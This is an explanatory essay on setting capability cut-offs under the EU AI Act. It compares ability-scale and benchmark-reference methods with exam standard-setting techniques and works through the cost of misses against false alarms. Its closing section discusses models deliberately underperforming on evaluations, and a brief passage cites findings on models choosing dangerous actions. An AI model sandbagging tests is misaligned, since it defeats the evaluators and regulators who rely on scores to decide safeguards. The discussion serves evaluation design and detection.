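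Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. A public ability scale with a public cut-off would make the definition depend less on those criteria.

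### From 14 abilities to four

Burden and colleagues deal with the definition of a general-purpose model. They interpret a wide range of tasks as a wide range of abilities, and from the list of 14 that Tolan and colleagues compiled they keep four:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A shorter list makes testing less work, and some of the other ten abilities, such as physical movement, are unnecessary for many demanding tasks. Burden and colleagues accept that other choices would be defensible. Their list leaves out memory, planning and metacognition, so a model's inability to remember anything between sessions would not count against it. A model also only needs to show each ability in one format. If it reasons well in text, it meets the reasoning requirement even if it can't reason about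 pictures.

They measure the abilities with ADeLe, which defines a model's ability as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. They then try several ways of turning the scores into a yes-or-no decision, one of which is to average them and apply a cut-off. The type of average matters when a model's scores differ across abilities. For a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 4, the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 3.3, and the harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of the reciprocals) is 2.5.

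The study applies this to 15 models. The distilled models in the table are small ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its large reasoning model.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Highest cut-off passed (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
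| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.81 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 2.63 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.35 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | None |
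| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.43 | None |

The same eight models pass at cut-offs of 3.0 and 3.5, but only four pass at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The type of average makes no difference at any of these cut-offs, because each model's scores on the chosen abilities are fairly even. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest the arithmetic mean, which is the easiest to understand.

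The alternative is to apply the cut-off to each ability separately and count the passes. Requiring a pass on every ability excludes models that are weak in only one, so Burden and colleagues suggest requiring passes in three of the four domains. In their trial, they tested a variant of this rule with six scores, separating comprehension from expression and quantitative from logical reasoning, and varied the required number of passes from one to six. Changing that number by one changed the status of several models.

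### Does a cut-off of 4.0 include GPT-4o?

Burden and colleagues say a threshold of 4.0 seems to separate out the models that users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o falls below that threshold, with an average of 3.90 and even lower geometric and harmonic means. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13.

The choice of abilities probably explains this ranking. In the ADeLe results, training a model to reason step by step improved its logic, its mathematics and its ability to pick out relevant information, all of which fall within the four domains. The domains don't include knowledge, which depends mostly on a model's size. A small model trained to reason can therefore outscore a much larger one that knows more. A regulator who wanted the law to cover GPT-4o could lower the cut-off to 3.75, which would still exclude the largest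 Llama model. But the regulator would then be choosing the cut-off to fit an opinion about GPT-4o, and the scale would add little to that opinion.

All four cut-offs are also stricter than the Act's guidance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the original ChatGPT, does not qualify even at the 3.0 cut-off. Neither does the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, three times the 1 billion given in the recital. Burden and colleagues chose this range to limit how many models would qualify, and they leave the final choice to the authorities.

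### What human norms would change

The levels in the trial came from ADeLe's written rubrics. Nobody had yet calibrated them by testing people, which Burden and colleagues propose to do next. Level 4, for example, would then mean a task that one person in 10,000 can do. For the lower levels, it would be enough to test a few dozen people on each question, with perhaps a few hundred questions per domain. For the higher levels, evaluators would extrapolate from easier questions or recruit specialists.

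Burden and colleagues prefer this to comparing a model with the average person, because an average doesn't show how much people differ. If everyone scores 50% on a test, a model that scores 37.5% scores below everyone. If people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the same model beats more than a third of them.

Norming would change the meaning of the cut-off, however. On the new scale, 4.0 would require a model to handle tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, which is an odd definition of competence. Elsewhere in the study, Burden and colleagues give a human-normed score of 50% as an example of a threshold. If that means tasks that half of people can do, it corresponds to level 0.3. Before using the trial's cut-off on the normed scale, a regulator would have to find out which normed level matches 4.0.

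The match may also differ by domain. Romero and colleagues roughly estimate that success becomes rarer much faster with each ADeLe level for attention than for comprehension, so the single cut-off in the trial may have required exceptional ability in one domain and fairly ordinary ability in another.

The choice of norm group would also matter. Burden and colleagues suggest choosing people whose education and expertise suit the domain, such as technically trained people for scientific reasoning and a broader sample for general language. This makes each comparison more informative, but levels in reasoning and comprehension would then refer to different groups of people.

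### A line at a reference model

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the definition based on the most advanced models. They combine models' results on several benchmarks into one score using the first principal component, then set the threshold at the score of a chosen reference model, without using any human data.

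Their worked example covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result written as a fraction, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each weight is the benchmark's weight in the first component divided by the standard deviation of models' results on it. GPQA-diamond therefore counts for most per percentage point because models' results on it were closest together. The constant sets the average of the 33 models to zero. For GPT-4o, the calculation is

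2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

Without rounding the weights, the result is 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues use this as the threshold, but stress that they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, as an illustration.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, hardest level | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
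| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the line. Some of the results conflict with the compute presumption. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but it scores below the line. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above the line, but it uses only about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the law's compute threshold.

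Models close to the line are harder to classify. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and three or four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by leaving out one benchmark at a time. Agreement with the original ranking was between 0.91 and 0.93 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.91, about 4% of model pairs change places. That is a small share, but if a model changes places with the reference model, that changes who has legal duties.

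Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save effort. For example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They also propose adding two benchmarks in which models work as agents, one for fixing software and one for machine learning.

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but under this scheme a low score would spare them work. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore publish exact test instructions, ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and let the regulator's result override the provider's if it was substantially better. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because they could put off customers. A score can also be too low by accident. In their own data, DeepSeek's R1 scored −2.66, far below much weaker models, because it kept running out of tokens before answering.

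### Updating the line every six months

Since the law refers to the most advanced models, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. The new line should fall between the weakest model that counts as most advanced and the strongest that doesn't. Somebody has to decide which models are the most advanced before drawing the line, so the formula can only apply that judgement to new models.

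The threshold in the example was out of date before publication. GPT-4o was the reference model for February 2025, but by July Hobbhahn and colleagues thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic choices. If the threshold were raised to o1-preview's score, only two of the 33 models would reach it.

The benchmarks aged as quickly. A model with perfect results on all four would score 4.90, 1.8 more than o3-mini. HumanEval and MATH account for less than 0.2 of that difference, so they could hardly distinguish o3-mini from a better model. GPT-6 Astra, which has near-perfect results on research-level mathematics, is far beyond what competition problems can measure.

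Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. This might be too late. The top three HumanEval results in their table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so their rule would have kept the benchmark, even though they suspected that it no longer distinguished between leading models. They would, however, let the regulator lower the maximum if a benchmark contains faulty questions. Replacing a benchmark also changes the formula, and old and new scores are then comparable only if enough models have been tested on both versions.

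### What stays fixed and what drifts

| | Burden and colleagues | Hobbhahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | General-purpose model | High-impact capabilities |
| Norm group | People, once the scale has human norms | Other AI models |
| Stays fixed | The difficulty of the tasks a model must handle | Roughly, the distance from the best models |
| Drifts | The number of models covered, which grows | The capability required, which rises |

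If the cut-off is a fixed level of difficulty, nearly every new model will eventually pass it. This is reasonable for defining a general-purpose model, since the law is meant to cover models that can do many things competently, even if every model can. Burden and colleagues also recommend recalibrating the cut-off periodically based on how new models perform. If regulators raised it whenever too many models passed, models would still be scored on the human scale, but the cut-off would in effect depend on other AI models.

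An AI norm group is easier to test than a human one. Every model can take the same questions under the same conditions, and nobody has to show that a question measures the same ability in a person and a machine. But the group is small, many of its members are closely related, and it improves within months. It may also lack some of the strongest models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models companies never release to the public may still fall under the Act. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether to include these models in the norm group and how to get their scores.

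If the threshold moves as models improve, a model can also lose its high-impact status while it is still dangerous. A model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon could still do so two years later, but by then it may be too far behind the best models to count as having high-impact capabilities. The Commission justifies letting the group change partly on the grounds that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because companies can repair the flaws a model finds, but less so for a weapon that has no new defence. The Commission could still designate such a model individually. A regulator could also keep the reference model fixed, which would turn Hobbhahn and colleagues' score into a criterion, but this would be hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the most advanced models.

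### Has the Commission adopted either method?

Neither study is Commission policy. Both carry a notice that their contents don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and both leave the final cut-off to the authorities. They are two of six studies by a pool of 15 outside experts, who worked between September 2024 and June 2025. The Joint Research Centre says this work informed the July 2025 guidelines, which doesn't mean the Commission adopted either method.

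A year later, Article 51 still relied on the compute figure. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for technical standards for general-purpose models either, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A provider whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but has no official test to check whether it does.

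## What would justify a cut-off for a model with uneven abilities?

Both EU studies explain how to score a model, but neither settles which score should trigger legal duties. Company policies often leave a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for not putting a number on its biological threshold. The threshold covers a model that would enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, but the developer doesn't say which benchmark or trial result would show that a model can do this.

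Exam boards have long turned such descriptions into pass marks. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from an American measurement association, quotes the psychometrician Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the lowest level of performance that is good enough for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the point on the test's scale that represents that level. A capability threshold corresponds to the performance standard and a cut-off to the passing score. People can therefore agree about which capability is dangerous and still choose the wrong cut-off.

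### The Angoff method

A common way to set a pass mark takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, set out the steps:

1. Officials describe what someone who passes should be able to do.
2. They recruit judges, usually 10 to 15, who know the subject and the candidates.
3. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
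4. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
5. The judges compare estimates, those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and anyone can revise.
6. The organisers add up each judge's estimates and average the totals.

Suppose three teachers rate four questions from the fractions test, with a borderline pupil defined as one who is only just ready for algebra.

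| Question | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade three quarters of a square | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Add two fifths and one fifth | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Add a half and a third | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Solve a word problem by dividing fractions | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | **3.30** | **2.90** | **3.40** |

The average total is 3.2 out of 4, or 80%. If the other 56 questions had similar ratings, the pass mark would be 48 out of 60. A borderline pupil would have about an even chance of reaching it. Officials can then adjust the mark, for example by lowering it if they would rather pass a doubtful candidate than fail one.

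To use this method on a test of dangerous capabilities, judges would have to imagine a borderline model, one that is only just capable of the help or harm that the threshold describes. Nobody has as much experience with such models as teachers have with borderline pupils. Uneven abilities also mean there may be several kinds of borderline model. One might reach the threshold through exceptional knowledge and another through exceptional planning, and their expected scores on the same test could be quite different.

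### The bookmark method

Judges estimate fewer probabilities with the bookmark method. The organisers first give the test to a large sample and use item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty. They put the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would be unlikely to get right. After discussion and usually two more rounds, the organisers convert the bookmarks into scores and take the median.

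The conversion depends on what "likely" means. The method's designers recommend a 67% chance of success. In the Rasch model, a person has a two-thirds chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly if their ability is 1 + ln 2, so the cut-off would be about 1.69. An 80% standard would raise it to 2.39, and a 50% standard would lower it to 1.

Judges mostly don't compensate by moving their bookmarks. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes an experiment in which 42 specialists set levels for an American test of adult literacy. The organisers told some groups to use 80%, others 67% and others 50%. For basic reading of prose, the median bookmark was at question 6 for both the 80% and 67% groups and at question 8 for the 50% group. The resulting cut-offs were 226, 211 and 205.5. Across the tests, the differences between bookmarks were generally too small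 to rule out chance, but the differences between cut-offs were generally large enough to do so.

AI evaluators make the same choice when they define a model's ability by a 50% success rate, as in ADeLe and METR's main time horizon. For a harmful task, 50% may be too high, because an attacker who can check each answer and easily try again might need only a 10% success rate. A 10% success rate on a question of difficulty 1 corresponds to an ability of −1.2, far below any of the three cut-offs above.

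### Do judges agree?

In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (2025), Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues divided 12 dental specialists at a Malaysian university into two panels with similar experience and backgrounds. Both panels applied the Angoff method to the same 20 multiple-choice questions. One panel's average pass mark was 49% and the other's was 66%, a difference of about three questions, even though the judges within each panel agreed well. On short-answer questions, the panels set pass marks of 52% and 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

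These panels were small, and the judges were new to the method and had no data on how students had performed. Other panels have agreed much more closely. Ho and colleagues cite research on nine licensing tests for American teachers, where independent panels of 14 to 23 judges set almost the same marks. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* found that two panels from independent Swedish dental schools rated the same exams consistently.

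Consistent judges can still be wrong. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on a 50-question science test. The predictions weren't very accurate, and they were worse for borderline students than for the whole group. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports that judges' probabilities were off by an average of 0.14 and describes this as tolerable. On a 60-question test, independent errors of that size would mostly cancel out and move a judge's total by about one mark. But if the judge were too optimistic by 0.14 on every question, the total would be 8.4 marks too high.

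Discussion may not correct this kind of bias. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes an earlier finding that discussion brought judges' estimates closer together but no closer to candidates' actual results. Showing judges those results is also risky. According to Ho and colleagues, judges in one experiment changed their estimates to fit performance data even when the researchers had manipulated the data.

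The instructions given to judges also affect the cut-off. In *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021), 15 teaching staff at a British medical school set pass marks for two tests. With the Angoff method, the average pass mark was about 41%. When the judges rated how important it was for students to know each answer, it was 12 to 14 percentage points higher. Agreement on individual questions was low with both methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it averaged about 0.19 for Angoff ratings before discussion and 0.38 after.

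Zieky and Perie conclude that there is no "true" cut-off that a perfect panel could discover. A panel can still publish its reasons and repeat the exercise with other judges, which would be better than a company or regulator choosing a number in private.

### Why a percentile can't say where harm begins

A norm-referenced pass mark doesn't require a panel. *Standard setting* compared two methods on an exam with 78 candidates. A mark one standard deviation below the average failed 12 of them, while the Angoff mark, set by seven clinicians, failed none. If scores follow a bell curve, the one-standard-deviation rule fails about 16% of any group, regardless of how many of its members are competent. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns that norm-referenced rules can pass incompetent candidates and fail competent ones.

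The pass mark also depends on the group used to set it. *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools* modelled a rule that fails about 5% of students, using questions that were identical across schools. The pass mark was stringent when set at the four highest-scoring schools and lenient when set at the four lowest-scoring schools.

A rule that required safeguards for any model above the 95th percentile of virologists would have the same weakness. Suppose a harmful procedure requires the laboratory knowledge needed to answer 40 questions correctly on a 60-question test. A model that answers 41 correctly has enough knowledge, whether 5% or 60% of virologists score higher.

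Zieky and Perie defend a limited use of norms. They argue that all cut-offs ultimately rest on norms, since nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. This argument works for pupils because a school standard that no pupil can meet is useless. But the difficulty of a harmful task doesn't depend on what most people can do, so evaluators have to study the task to find out which abilities it requires. Norms are more useful for estimating how much a model would help an attacker. If millions of people already have an ability, an attacker can probably find it without AI, whereas a model that supplies a very rare ability could make a large difference.

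### Weighing false alarms against misses

Even with good evidence about a task, evaluators will rarely be certain that a model can do it. They may require safeguards for a model that isn't dangerous (a false alarm) or fail to require them for one that is (a miss). *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes both problems for the EU's legal categories. A label that covers too many models could stifle innovation and burden small companies, while one that covers too few would leave serious dangers unaddressed.

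Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the safeguards are wasted if the model is safe. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, they should act when the probability exceeds 1%. Zieky and Perie apply the same reasoning to exams. If passing an unqualified candidate is three times as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark should be the score at which 75% of candidates are qualified.

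To turn this into a cut-off, evaluators need to know how the probability of danger rises with the test score. Exam organisers estimate a similar relationship using the contrasting groups method. Judges examine candidates' actual work without seeing their scores and sort the candidates into qualified and unqualified. The organisers then calculate the share who are qualified at each score. AI evaluators could use expensive evidence, such as controlled trials with novices, to sort models into dangerous and safe, and then compare the two groups' scores on a cheaper benchmark.

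Suppose this shows that half of the models that score 60 are dangerous, and that the odds of danger fall by two-thirds for every 5.5 points below 60.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60 |
| 3 times | 25% | 54.5 |
| 99 times | 1% | 37 |

The cut-off moves by 23 points although the models and the test have not changed. The low cut-off is also the least certain, because it depends on how often rare low-scoring models turn out to be dangerous. Zieky and Perie suggest that judges classify at least 100 candidates at each performance level. Nobody has 100 independently developed dangerous models to study, so the probabilities for AI will still depend partly on judgement.

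The rule assumes that acting prevents the harm, and it gives different cut-offs for different safeguards. If a miss causes a loss of 99 units, an extra filter that causes a loss of 1 unit is worthwhile above a probability of 1%. Withdrawing the model, at a loss of 33 units, is worthwhile only above 25%, and only if a less drastic measure wouldn't work. It therefore makes more sense to set several cut-offs with increasingly drastic responses than to draw a single line between safe and dangerous.

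### What an average does to an uneven profile

The calculation so far uses a single test score, but a model with uneven abilities has several. The AGI score of 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 is the arithmetic mean of its ten component scores. The geometric mean of the same scores is zero, because it depends on their product and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean lets exceptional strengths make up for severe weaknesses, which he considers incompatible with general intelligence. He proposes averaging over a family of means that runs from the arithmetic through the geometric to the harmonic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. To keep zeros from making the result zero, he replaces them with one millionth of full marks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, based on an earlier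 total of 58%.

With the final component scores, that replacement raises the geometric mean from zero to 15% if the floor is one millionth, and to 39% if the floor is 1%. If GPT-5's memory storage actually improved from 0 to 3 out of 10, its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%.

Examiners have a similar choice between compensatory scoring, which lets a high mark in one subject offset a low mark in another, and conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in each. In Zieky and Perie's example, a student scores 20 in geometry, where the cut-off is 26, and 36 in algebra, where the cut-off is 30. The student passes under compensatory scoring and fails under conjunctive scoring. Compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable because it uses all the questions together. But it makes little sense for a language exam, where reading well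 doesn't make up for being unable to speak.

Both kinds of scoring can be sensible ways to certify that someone is good enough. A strict conjunctive rule, for example, protects the public from a pilot who can take off but not land. A safety rule for AI has the opposite purpose. Its safeguards apply only to models that "pass", so a weakness that makes a model fail can exempt it from them.

### A harmful task that needs two abilities

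Suppose a harmful task requires at least 8 out of 10 in both specialist knowledge and planning, and nothing else. Three invented models have the following scores.

| Model | Knowledge | Planning | Long-term memory | Vision | Average | Can do the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | Yes |
| All-rounder | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | No |
| Encyclopedia | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | No |

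If safeguards apply to models with an average of at least 6, they apply to All-rounder, which can't do the task, but not to Specialist, which can. Requiring at least 6 in every ability gives the same result. A geometric mean gives Specialist a score of only 3.0, which makes it look even safer.

Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A model could do the task with 8 in knowledge, 8 in planning and zero in everything else, for an average of 4. The cut-off would have to be 4 to include every model that can do the task, but it would then also include a harmless model that scored 4 in everything. With ten equally weighted abilities, as in the AGI score, the cut-off would have to be 16%, which is lower than GPT-4's score of 27%.

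Separate cut-offs of 8 for knowledge and planning classify all three models correctly. They work because the example specifies what the task requires. Real evaluators have to find this out, and other harmful tasks would need other combinations. Measurement error also causes more misses when a model has to reach two cut-offs. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting that Specialist meets the requirement, and the errors are independent, there is an 81% chance that both will. When a miss could cause serious harm, evaluators should set each cut-off somewhat below the level that the task requires.

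### What tools and people can supply

Encyclopedia can't do the task alone because its planning is too weak. Suppose it works with a person who scores 8 in planning but only 4 in knowledge. The person can't do the task alone either, but together they have 9 in knowledge and 8 in planning. The model's planning score doesn't matter for this user, so a rule that covers only models with high scores in both abilities would wrongly exempt Encyclopedia.

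Tools can also fill gaps, as when a file of notes partly replaces long-term memory or a search engine supplies knowledge, and someone may connect a tool after testing ends. Vanschoren notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models counts access to tools, ease of scaling, release strategy and human oversight among the sources of risk. A cut-off therefore has to specify the setup as well as the score.

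The higher of the two partners' scores is only a rough guide to what they can do together, because the person may not be able to use the model's advice. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners, for example, found no clear benefit from access to AI models. Evaluators can use ability profiles to decide which partnerships to test, but they need trials with people to find out whether those partnerships work. The company thresholds based on help to novices or experts are better suited to judging partnerships than a threshold based on the model's abilities alone.

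### Do general scores predict dangerous capabilities?

A general score would still be a useful warning if models that did well on ordinary benchmarks were usually the ones with dangerous capabilities. The strong correlations between benchmarks give some reason to expect this, but how strong would the prediction have to be?

Suppose a general score explains 75% of the variation in a test of dangerous knowledge, about as much as the general factor explains in several studies of ordinary benchmarks. The correlation would be 0.87, and predictions would typically be off by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that danger begins 1.5 standard deviations above the average on the specialised test. A model whose general score is 1 standard deviation above average has a predicted specialised score 0.87 standard deviations above average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 10%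 chance of being above the danger threshold. That chance justifies acting if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

Direct evidence suggests that a model's general knowledge can be a misleading guide to its more specific knowledge. *FUSE* (2026) tested models on 3,773 science questions, 138 of which it classifies as enabling misuse. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, had the largest drop in accuracy, scoring 16.8 percentage points lower on this subset than on the whole set. Kimi K3, a much newer model, scored 14.8 points lower. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates knowledge of hazards. But these drops don't show that a general score is useless for prediction, because it could still rank models correctly if their accuracy fell by similar amounts.

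*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and their tendency to choose dangerous actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, but Gemini's tendency was among the strongest and much stronger than Claude's. These results show what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and someone who modifies a model may be able to remove its reluctance.

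Vanschoren argues that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks could still help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and proposes combining a general capability test with tests for specific risks. Only models that pass a general cut-off or are meant for high-risk fields would take the most demanding tests, which would save money. This is sensible if the general cut-off is low, but with a high one Specialist might never take the test that would reveal what it can do. A developer could also describe such a model as a general assistant, so the exception for high-risk fields might not cover it.

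### When a model does worse than it could

All of these cut-offs assume that a low score means low ability. But a model might score below its ability, either because someone trained it to or because of tendencies its developers didn't intend.

Even occasional underperformance can change what a low score justifies. Suppose 10% of models like the one under test are dangerous. The test correctly gives a high score to 95% of dangerous models that try their best, and wrongly gives one to 10% of safe models. After a low score, the probability of danger is

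(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.6%

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified only when the probability of danger is above 1%. The probability after a low score is below that, so evaluators needn't act. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous models deliberately underperform and always get a low score. Only 66.5% of dangerous models then get a high score, and the probability of danger after a low score rises to 4%, which is enough to justify safeguards.

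Lowering the cut-off helps if models underperform by a few points, but not if they can control how far they underperform. To detect deliberate underperformance, evaluators can present the same task with different stated purposes and look for inconsistent results, or train the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A high score on new questions is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if there is also good evidence that it was trying.
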